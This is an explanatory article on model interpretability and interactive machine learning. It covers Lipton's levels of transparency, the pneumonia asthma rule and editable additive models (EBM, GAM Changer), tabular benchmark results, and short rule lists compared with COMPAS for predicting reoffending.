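# Inspecting machine learning models and learning with a person in the loop

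## What it means to inspect a model and to put a person in the learning loop

In machine learning, a computer program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. The resulting program, called a model, turns an input (a patient's record, a photograph, a sentence) into an output (a risk, a label, the next word). Researchers often call such models black boxes because anyone can observe the inputs and outputs, but the workings in between are either hidden or make no sense to the person looking at them.

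Two lines of research respond to this. In the first, which focuses on the finished model, researchers build models that a person can read or devise ways to analyse models that a person can't. In the second, they let a person watch and redirect the process that produces the result. This second line also includes searches that are not learning in the narrow sense, such as planning a delivery route, because there too a machine works through more possibilities than anybody could follow.

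### Training and parameters

A model might estimate the monthly rent of a flat as 200 euros, plus 14 for every square metre of floor area, minus 6 for every minute's walk to the nearest station. These three numbers are the model's parameters. Training sets them, so nobody has to type them in. It starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the model's estimates with the actual rents of a few thousand flats and shifts each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, until the error stops falling. Anyone can see from the trained parameters that each extra minute of walking lowers the estimated rent by 6 euros.

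A neural network usually gets its parameters by much the same procedure, but it has far more of them, and they are arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own parameters, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The effect of any one parameter therefore depends on many others and on the input. At one number per second, a person would need eleven and a half days to read a million parameters and nearly thirty-two years to read a billion. The bigger problem is that, unlike "6 euros a minute", a single parameter in the network has no meaning of its own. Swapping two units within a layer, along with every parameter that leads into or out of them, would rearrange the list of parameters without changing any output.

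Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want to understand even models that predict well because the score that training optimises differs from what matters once the model is in use. Developers normally test a model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. A model can easily pass such a test while relying on a spurious feature, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in that source but not where the model will be used. Some aims are also hard to express as a score. Lipton's example is a hiring model, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although developers can't directly optimise the last two.

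### Two senses of "glass box"

The opposite of a black box is a glass box, a term that research communities use in different ways. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a software package from Microsoft, uses it for models designed for people to read: linear models such as the rent formula, short lists of if-then rules, and additive models, which sum one curve per input. A glass-box model in this sense is a trained model whose whole decision rule a person can read. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2017) applies the term to a procedure, where opening the black box means bringing a person into the algorithm's loop while it is still running. A glass-box algorithm is thus a learning or search procedure whose running state a person can see and change before it finishes.

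An inspectable model and a person in the learning loop can each exist without the other. Suppose an office wants a junk mail filter. A program runs overnight, tries every list of three rules it can form from a fixed vocabulary, and prints the most accurate one. Anyone in the office can apply those rules by hand, so the model is a glass box, even though nobody could watch or intervene while the program ran. Now suppose the office trains a neural network instead. After each round of training, a clerk sees which messages the network misfiles and the penalty that training attaches to each kind of mistake. The clerk multiplies the penalty for losing a customer's letter by ten and watches the next round. The algorithm is now at least partly a glass box, but the model it produces is not, because it consists of a million numbers.

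Taking part in a model's training does not by itmake the model legible to a person. The Wekinator, which Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) describe in *Power to the People*, a survey of interactive learning, lets musicians build instruments controlled by gestures. A musician records pairs of gestures and sounds, a neural network learns to fill in the sounds for gestures in between, and the musician plays the result at once and adjusts the examples. The musician steers the training closely but never inspects the network. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) complain more generally that a user can be in the loop and still face a learner that is mostly a black box.

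### Three levels of transparency, and explanation after the fact

The claim that a person can read a model is ambiguous, even when it refers only to finished models. Lipton distinguished three levels at which a model might be transparent.

An entire model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton pointed out that human capacity is limited enough for the disagreement to span only a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that a model can be large even when a single prediction takes little work. A decision tree, which sorts a case through a series of questions, may contain thousands of questions while any single case meets only ten, so a person could work out one prediction without being able to survey the tree. No type of model is therefore readable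 by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatability have to impose it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its decision trees to do this.

Decomposability requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation, as the 6 euros a minute did. This rules out models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs, even if they have few of them. Lipton warned against taking the apparent meaning of a part at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The weight is easy to read either way, but a reader who took it for the effect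 of the vaccine would be badly misled in at least one of the two cases.

Lipton's remaining level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. In 2016 Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons researchers did not understand. Algorithmic transparency differs from a glass-box algorithm, though the two are easy to confuse. A proof that training converges doesn't let anyone intervene in it, and the clerk with the penalty slider can intervene without such a proof.

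Later authors have used the three terms more loosely. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't support this. A formula with three anonymous inputs is simulatable because a person can easily work through it by hand, but it isn't decomposable because its parts mean nothing to that person. Lipton also described a trade-off between decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Deep networks tend to run on raw inputs that make sense to people, while linear models often need hand-engineered inputs to match their accuracy. Choosing the linear model can therefore mean gaining algorithmic transparency and losing decomposability.

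All of this contrasts with post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Lipton sorted such accounts into a few types:

- text, as when a second model generates a verbal justification;
- visualisations of what a network has learned;
- local explanations, which describe the model's behaviour only near one input;
- explanation by example, where the system reports the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the present one.

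Adding an explanation to a black box lets the developer keep the accurate model, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation the model performs. Lipton cites a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another was trained to imitate human players' explanations. The second model's text could therefore sound plausible but have little to do with why the first model chose its moves. Local explanations can also be unstable. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output, can look very different after a change to a single pixel.

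Lipton observed that human decision-makers don't have any of the three kinds of transparency either. They offer only post-hoc explanations, which can also be wrong. Admissions officers, for example, have credited "leadership" for decisions that followed race or gender. Lipton's observation seems right. It weakens the argument that machines should be transparent simply because people are, but it is also a reason not to be satisfied with machines that explain themselves as people do.

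### Four pipelines and the place of the person

Lipton set interactive learning aside, but Holzinger (2016) made it the subject of *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*. He began by asking where in the process the person takes part, and he drew four pipelines.

In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled raw data, for instance by grouping patients with similar records. In supervised learning, people first label each training example with the right answer, or select the features that the algorithm will use, and the algorithm learns to map inputs to answers. In semi-supervised learning, only some examples have labels, and the algorithm extends them to similar unlabelled examples. In the interactive pipeline, an expert takes part in the learning phase itself and influences it step by step, for example by adjusting the measure of distance between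 two cases or the loss that the algorithm tries to minimise. All four can involve a person, since an expert can check the final results even in unsupervised learning, but they differ in when that person can act.

Clustering shows why that timing might matter. In Holzinger's example of a car showroom, a mechanic might group the cars by engine capacity and a mother of three by luggage space, and nothing in the data determines which grouping is correct. He describes an interactive method by Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski in which the algorithm proposes an initial grouping and the user asks it to split one group or merge two others. The algorithm makes a local change to meet each request, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied. Labels prepared beforehand would not do quite the same job, because the user may recognise a bad group only on seeing it.

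Holzinger defines interactive machine learning as any algorithm that exchanges information with agents, which may be people, and can use the exchange to improve how it learns. This definition is broader than his own fourth pipeline, the interactive one, because it also covers programs that learn from other programs, and he counts the human annotators of active learning among the agents. A narrower usage fits that pipeline better, in which a person intervenes repeatedly while the algorithm runs rather than only supplying labels beforehand.

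Amershi and colleagues emphasize how the model updates in interactive learning. They wrote that updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes it drastically). They contrast this with a project in which machine learning specialists clustered protein structures for biochemists. The specialists computed a clustering, met the biochemists, heard that two particular proteins did not belong together, adjusted the settings and brought a new clustering to the next meeting. This process incorporated the biochemists' knowledge, but so slowly that the specialists eventually built algorithms for exploring many clusterings in one sitting.

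Labelling can also be interactive, so the boundary is less clear than the four pipelines suggest. Amershi and colleagues describe Crayons, a system that Fails and Olsen presented in 2003. The user paints brushstrokes on a photograph to mark some pixels as foreground, such as a hand, and others as background. The system immediately shows how it would divide the whole image, and the user paints again where it is wrong, typically along the edges of the hand. The strokes are only labels, but unlike in ordinary labelling, the user sees the current result and uses it to decide what to label next.

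In active learning, the algorithm makes that decision. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) defines the approach by the idea that an algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it selects the data it learns from. It usually starts with a small set of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The algorithm fits a model to the labelled set, picks an example from the pool that the model is least certain about, asks an annotator to label it and fits the model again. Settles illustrates the gain with 400 artificial points from two overlapping clouds. A simple classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points reached an accuracy of 0.7 on the rest, compared with 0.9 when the algorithm chose the 30 points. Those data suit the method. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy was 0.810 with 30 chosen labels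 and 0.730 with 30 random ones, a smaller gain but still useful when labels are expensive.

In active learning, the annotator only answers questions, a role researchers call the oracle. Amershi and colleagues report a study by Cakmak and colleagues in which people taught a robot by example. Those who faced a constant stream of questions from the robot found it annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. Teso and Kersting object that the annotator cannot see the model's current predictions or what effect an answer has had. Active learning therefore puts a person in the loop without letting them inspect the algorithm. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) argues that across the wide range of systems called "human-in-the-loop", the AI module keeps control of the decision process and people only guide it to a better optimum.

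Holzinger conceded in 2016 that there was little quantitative evidence of how much a person's participation improves the result, and the 2017 paper with his colleagues repeated this almost word for word. One reason is that a laboratory can copy data and code exactly but can't copy the person who took part, so experiments on interactive learning are slow to run and hard to replicate.

### The travelling salesman problem

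Holzinger expected the most from human input on problems that are too large to search exhaustively. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of a set of cities exactly once, given the distance between every two of them. This is a combinatorial problem, a search for the best arrangement among finitely many. The search for the best three-rule junk filter was another, which is part of the reason work on learning and work on route planning overlap.

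Holzinger and colleagues state the problem in its usual algebraic form. Let c_ij be the cost of going from city i to city j, and let x_ij be 1 if the trip goes directly from i to j and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimise the sum of all c_ij · x_ij. The trip must enter every city once and leave every city once. These two conditions would still allow several separate loops, so a further condition limits the trip to at most |S| − 1 direct links within any group S of cities smaller than the whole. Nearly every subset of the cities has its own such condition, and the number of subsets doubles with each city added.

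The number of possible tours grows faster still. With fourteen cities and a fixed starting point, the other thirteen can follow in 13! orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 13!/2 = 3,113,510,400 distinct tours. A computer that checks a billion tours per second would need about three seconds for fourteen cities, almost two years for twenty, and nearly ten million years for twenty-five. These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because an exact method doesn't have to list every tour. Dynamic programming, which stores the best partial route for each subset of cities, takes on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps, or roughly three million for fourteen cities. But 2ⁿ also eventually grows too large for any computer.

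The problem is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of cities n, such as n² or n³, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice people use heuristics, rules that tend to find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best. A simple heuristic is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. A more elaborate one is ant colony optimisation, in which simulated ants reinforce the links of short tours.

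Local search is a heuristic that starts from a complete tour and improves it by repeated small changes. The classic change, known as 2-opt, removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way. For example, if four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a tour along two opposite sides and both diagonals has a length of about 4.83. Replacing the diagonals with the two unused sides shortens it to 4, the best possible. With fourteen cities there are 77 such exchanges to try at each step, which takes very little time. The procedure stops when no single exchange shortens the tour. The result may still be longer than the best tour, and a person who is watching might then see a larger rearrangement worth trying.

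Holzinger made a stronger claim for human input. He wrote that it greatly reduces the complexity of "what would otherwise be an NP-hard problem", and elsewhere that an expert can help with problems that would otherwise remain NP-hard. Taken literally, this is confused, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a whole class of problems, with no limit on their size. A single map of fourteen cities is neither NP-hard nor easy in that sense, and a hint about it can't change the class it belongs to.

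A hint can reduce the work on that map. Suppose a person says that two of the fourteen cities, close together in a corner, must be neighbours on the best tour. Of the 3,113,510,400 tours, 12! = 479,001,600 contain that link, so an exhaustive search has less than a sixth as many tours to check. If the person is wrong, the search will miss the best tour.

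## A pneumonia-risk model that doctors could read and edit

A person can correct a model after training if the model is readable enough to show what needs correcting. The standard example goes back to a mid-1990s project that compared machine learning methods for estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals could use these estimates to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. This would save money and protect the low-risk patients, because a hospital is a dangerous place for anyone with a weakened immune system.

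### The asthma rule

One of the methods learned if-then rules from patients' records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than the average patient. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. The records showed how patients fared after doctors had decided how to treat them, but the model was meant to inform that decision. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

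The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

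The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks certainly had too. Nobody could check this by reading a network, but it's hard to doubt, since the networks trained on the same kind of records and fitted them better. The researchers could have dealt with asthma by retraining the networks without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or altering the recorded outcomes, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see its weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

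### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a kind of model that they hoped would be as accurate as a black box and as easy to repair as logistic regression. It belongs to the family of generalized additive models, which have the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g transforms p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can be any real number. On the right, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature into a score, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that turns two features jointly into a score. A standard additive model leaves out the surfaces, and logistic regression is a standard additive model in which every curve is a straight line.

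A person can read such a model because each curve can be drawn as a graph of the score against the feature, and each surface as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve and surface so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive score then means the feature raises the patient's risk above the baseline, and a negative score means the feature lowers it.

The following patient and all of her scores are invented, and the model is much smaller than the real one.

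| Term | Patient's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.30 |
| Age | 78 | +0.15 |
| Respiration rate | 36 breaths a minute | +0.45 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | −0.05 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 45 | +0.30 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.40 |
| Age with respiration rate | 78 and 36 | +0.10 |
| Total | | −1.75 |

The total of −1.75 converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.75), or about 0.15. Without the asthma score, the total would be −1.35 and the probability about 0.21. If the hospital admitted only patients with a risk above 20 per cent, it would send this patient home solely because of the asthma score.

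### How training draws the curves

Statisticians have long fitted additive models with splines, which are smooth curves. Caruana and colleagues found that on the pneumonia data, splines missed detail and were closer to logistic regression in accuracy, so they used small decision trees instead. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) in the InterpretML package is the widely used implementation of this approach. The default settings below are those that Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability, Then What?* to train an EBM on the same patients.

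1. The algorithm divides each continuous feature into at most 256 bins and sets every curve to zero, so that at first everyone has the same predicted risk.
2. For each patient, it subtracts the predicted probability of death from what happened (1 or 0). The difference is the residual.
3. It fits a tree with only a few splits that predicts the residuals from the first feature alone. It multiplies the tree's output by 0.01 and adds the result to that feature's curve.
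4. It recomputes the residuals and does the same for the second feature, then the third, and so on. After the last feature it returns to the first. It goes round many times, until predictions on held-out patients stop improving.
5. It then leaves the curves alone and ranks every pair of features by how much of the remaining residuals a joint surface could explain. It keeps the best few pairs and fits their surfaces with small trees as well.

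An ordinary boosted-tree model also adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, but each tree can mix several features, so nobody can separate the effect of age from the rest. In an EBM, each first-stage tree uses only one feature. All the trees for age therefore add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the reader can look at instead of the trees. Because the algorithm takes small steps and rotates through the features, it shares the credit between two features that carry the same information instead of giving it all to whichever came first.

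Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the spread among the 100 versions to put rough error bars on each curve. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, so the finished model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs.

### Accuracy, and what the graphs revealed

The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a newer problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. This second dataset had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The AUC on the test patients was as follows:

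| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models scored highest on pneumonia, though less than 0.02 separates the best model in the table from the worst. The table omits the neural networks of the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues put about 0.02 above logistic regression on this dataset. That would make them roughly level with the additive model with pairs. On these two problems the readable model gave up almost no accuracy, but this isn't enough to conclude that readable models are better than black boxes.

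The additive model outperformed logistic regression partly because its curves were fitted to the data. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into ranges (for age, 18 to 39, 40 to 54 and so on). When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the effect appeared as a graph that anyone could see and set to zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and get more of it. The researchers in the 1990s project hadn't noticed either of these two patterns, which supports their decision not to use the networks on patients.

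Other graphs revealed quirks in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had entered zero for the 91 per cent of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured. The age curve was flat up to 50 and then rose, steeply from 66, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Retirement might explain the jump at 67, since it changes people's activity and insurance. The jump at 86 could reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or chance variation in the sample. The drop after 100 probably isn't real, because so few patients were that old.

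The readmission model is harder to call transparent because it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues didn't try to go through them all. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, all six were drugs that pointed to cancer and aggressive chemotherapy. These lists make a single prediction fairly easy to follow, but a doctor looking for another error like the asthma term would have to look through thousands of graphs. A term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk would never appear among the six that raise it most.

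### Editing the curves by hand

Caruana and colleagues proposed that experts could redraw a faulty curve, but in practice this meant writing code, which most doctors don't do. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a browser program for editing the curves with a mouse. The user selects a stretch of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with its neighbour on the left or right, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the stretch rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

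For the pneumonia model, a machine learning researcher made the edits on a shared screen while discussing them with a physician. They made three changes:

- They raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of those slightly younger, because the physicians feared that the drop would deprive very old people of care.
- They replaced the jump at 86, which added 4.89 percentage points to the predicted probability of death from one birthday to the next, with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.
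- They set the effect of having asthma to zero. They called this a conservative edit, since one could argue that the score should be positive.

GAM Changer shows the consequences of an edit as the user makes it. One panel recomputes accuracy on a sample of patients, either for everyone, for those the edit affects or for a subgroup such as women. The edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, which is two of the 5,000 patients in the sample. Both were among the 28 patients in the edited range, and both survived, but the edited model classed them as likely to die. A second panel compares the affected patients with the rest on every other feature. For this edit, it showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer. A third panel records each change with a note of the reason and lets the user undo it. The program won't save the model until the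 user has confirmed every edit.

In a second case, a physician removed some irregularities from a model and kept others. He had trained it on data from 26,564 children to predict which of them should get treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He removed several small dips in predicted risk at high temperatures because he feared that a child whose temperature fell in one of them might die. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," he said. He kept a plateau in the curve for moderately fast breathing because children with asthma or bronchiolitis breathe like that and mostly don't need treatment for sepsis. He also counted implausibly low blood pressure readings as high risk, even though most were probably errors, because he preferred a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues would edit in the other direction for prostate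 cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

The accuracy panel helps users catch accidental edits, but it can't show whether a deliberate edit is right. The sample patients come from the same hospitals as the training data, and the asthma patients among them survived thanks to intensive care, so even a correct edit to the asthma term would probably lower accuracy on those records a little. Wang and colleagues accept this and treat accuracy on existing data as secondary. The real test is how an edited model performs in use. In 2022 they had yet to run that test, but they planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there.

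In a study of the tool, seven data scientists edited a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven gave the tool the top mark for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the online forum of a library for additive models, so they were already inclined to like it. The loan model gave people with almost no debt slightly worse scores than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt often have no record of repaying anything. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another refused to change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anybody with access to the model could add whatever relationship they liked. People who can read the same model may well disagree about how to edit it. Other researchers have run experiments to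 test whether people notice a faulty curve in the first place.

### When two features share one effect

The main objection to reading and editing such curves is that features can be correlated. Suppose the records list both asthma and an inhaler prescription, and every patient in the training data has either both or neither. The following three models then make identical predictions for all of these patients.

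| | Asthma score | Inhaler score | Total for a patient with both | Total after someone deletes the asthma term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Model B | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Model C | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.70 |

No test on these patients could favour one model over another, but a doctor would read them very differently. In model C, asthma appears to raise the risk, as it should, so nobody would think of editing the asthma term. Deleting that term repairs model A, half repairs model B and makes model C worse. An EBM would probably end up near model B, because it cycles through the features during training and so splits the effect between them. This makes the curves less arbitrary, but deleting one term is then likely to leave part of the effect behind.

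Real features rarely match so perfectly, so the data usually favour some curves over others, but often only slightly. Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often occur with asthma, so a hospital that set only the asthma term to zero could still underestimate the risk of asthma patients. The set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one is called the Rashomon set, and it matters for short rule lists too.

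Caruana and colleagues concede most of this. They warn against reading the curves as causal, and note that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of correlated features. In their view, a curve accurately shows how the model reaches its predictions, but it takes further study to tell whether a bump reflects overfitting, a correlated feature, an unmeasured factor or a fact about pneumonia. They argue that with a black box nobody would know to ask. They assume that boosted trees contain similar jumps in risk at 67 and 86, which go unexamined because no one can see them.

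Editing also has an advantage over removing a feature and retraining. Deleting a term from a trained additive model leaves the other curves unchanged. If the hospital instead removed the asthma column and retrained, the new model could assign the missing effect to wheezing and chronic lung disease. The editor can also inspect and change the graphs of related features, which GAM Changer's comparison panel helps to find.

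I think this reply works better for reading the model than for editing it. The curves show what the model does, whatever caused them, but anyone who edits a curve is making a claim about what would happen to patients under different care, which neither the model nor the data can confirm. Records of asthma patients whom doctors had sent home would help, but sending patients home to collect such records would usually be unethical.

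### The accuracy comparison in 2025 and 2026

One argument for additive models is that they give up little accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. More recent results on a larger benchmark are less favourable to additive models.

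For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They tuned the EBM over a range of settings that its developers supplied. They rank methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91 per cent of datasets. The scores below come from *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a newer model. All but the first two scores are for tuned versions that blend several settings.

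| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71 per cent of datasets. The gap is smaller in classification (predicting a category, such as death or survival) than in regression (predicting a number). In regression the EBM falls slightly behind the random forest, but 13 datasets are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The EBM still does well at regression among readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets and ranked EBMs and symbolic regression, which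 searches for a short formula, at the top.

The foundation models are much further ahead. These are large neural networks already trained on a great many tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the missing labels without further training. TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97 per cent of datasets. Its developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives it almost the same rating, 1,866. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. That is fair for the plainer networks in the TabArena ranking, two of which score 1,271 and 1,194, but Erickson and colleagues found foundation models to be strongest on small datasets.

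Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method can score poorly even if it loses only narrowly. The ranking therefore also reports how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. This gap is 20.6 per cent for the EBM, 17.1 per cent for LightGBM and 7.6 per cent for TabPFN-3.5, which puts the EBM slightly behind boosted trees and well behind foundation models. This is probably because some outcomes depend on many features jointly, which curves and a few two-feature surfaces can't express.

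A hospital choosing a model for pneumonia patients should still be careful with these rankings. Erickson and colleagues included only datasets that are suited to a random split into training and test cases, and left for later work the problem of data that changes between training and use. On a random split of the pneumonia records, a model gains accuracy by predicting that asthma patients will survive.

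Foundation models might also help to build better additive models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to choose which feature interactions to include. Although a black box would guide the design, doctors would still have graphs to read and edit.

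## Short rules for predicting reoffending

A doctor would have to look at 56 graphs to check the whole pneumonia model, but a list of if-then rules can be short enough to memorise. The most discussed example comes from American courts, where judges consult risk scores when they decide on bail and parole. One widely used score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe, now Equivant, sells to the justice system. It combines more than 130 inputs into a number from 1 to 10, using a formula that the company keeps secret. Many of the inputs come from a questionnaire on topics such as how often the person has moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison.

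In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the records of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014, including whether each person faced a new charge within two years. Among people with no new charge, black defendants had received a medium or high score much more often than white defendants. Among people with a new charge, white defendants had received a low score more often than black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was racially biased, but without the formula nobody outside the company could determine what caused these differences.

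### Three rules and 130 inputs

COMPAS's users apparently assumed that a transparent model would predict less well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested that assumption on the Broward records. They wrote a program called CORELS, which searches for the best short rule list and proves that no better one exists. A typical result was:

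1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues trained and tested CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the 6,907 complete records. In seven rounds it produced this list or one much like it. In the other three it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. On the people held back, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, counting a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is three or four people in a test group of 692, less than the variation between rounds.

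Neither figure is impressive, since about 46 per cent of the people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54 per cent of the time. But Angelino and colleagues tried eight other learning methods, including random forests, and found no statistically significant difference among them. The records probably don't contain enough information to predict more accurately who will face a new charge. Even a list that used only age and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS.

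The comparison favours the rule list in one respect, because CORELS learned from Broward County's own records, while experts designed COMPAS from surveys for use in many places. In Broward County, COMPAS's secret formula and long questionnaire gave no visible gain in accuracy over the three rules, but this doesn't show that the rules would match COMPAS elsewhere.

The rules are also relevant to the dispute about race. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race as an input, none of the best lists included it. The lists still made almost the same pattern of mistakes as COMPAS, with more false alarms for black defendants and more missed cases for white ones. Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had 4.4 recorded crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants, so any rule that relies on age and criminal record will flag more of them. This could also explain the pattern in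 COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues argue that people can debate fairness more easily when they can read the rules, but they don't claim that this makes either model fair.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS, generalized from cases like this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that when a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should use a model that people can read instead of adding a post-hoc explanation to one they can't.

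Her main reason is that such explanations can't be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, one could discard the black box and use the explanation. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs closely may use different inputs. In the Broward data, race correlates with age and criminal record, so a second model could imitate a risk score quite well by predicting that people will reoffend because they are black, even though the score never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and treated the result as a description of COMPAS.

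An explanation can also be accurate but useless. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They highlight nearly the same parts of the picture. The maps show which parts the network uses, but not how it uses them.

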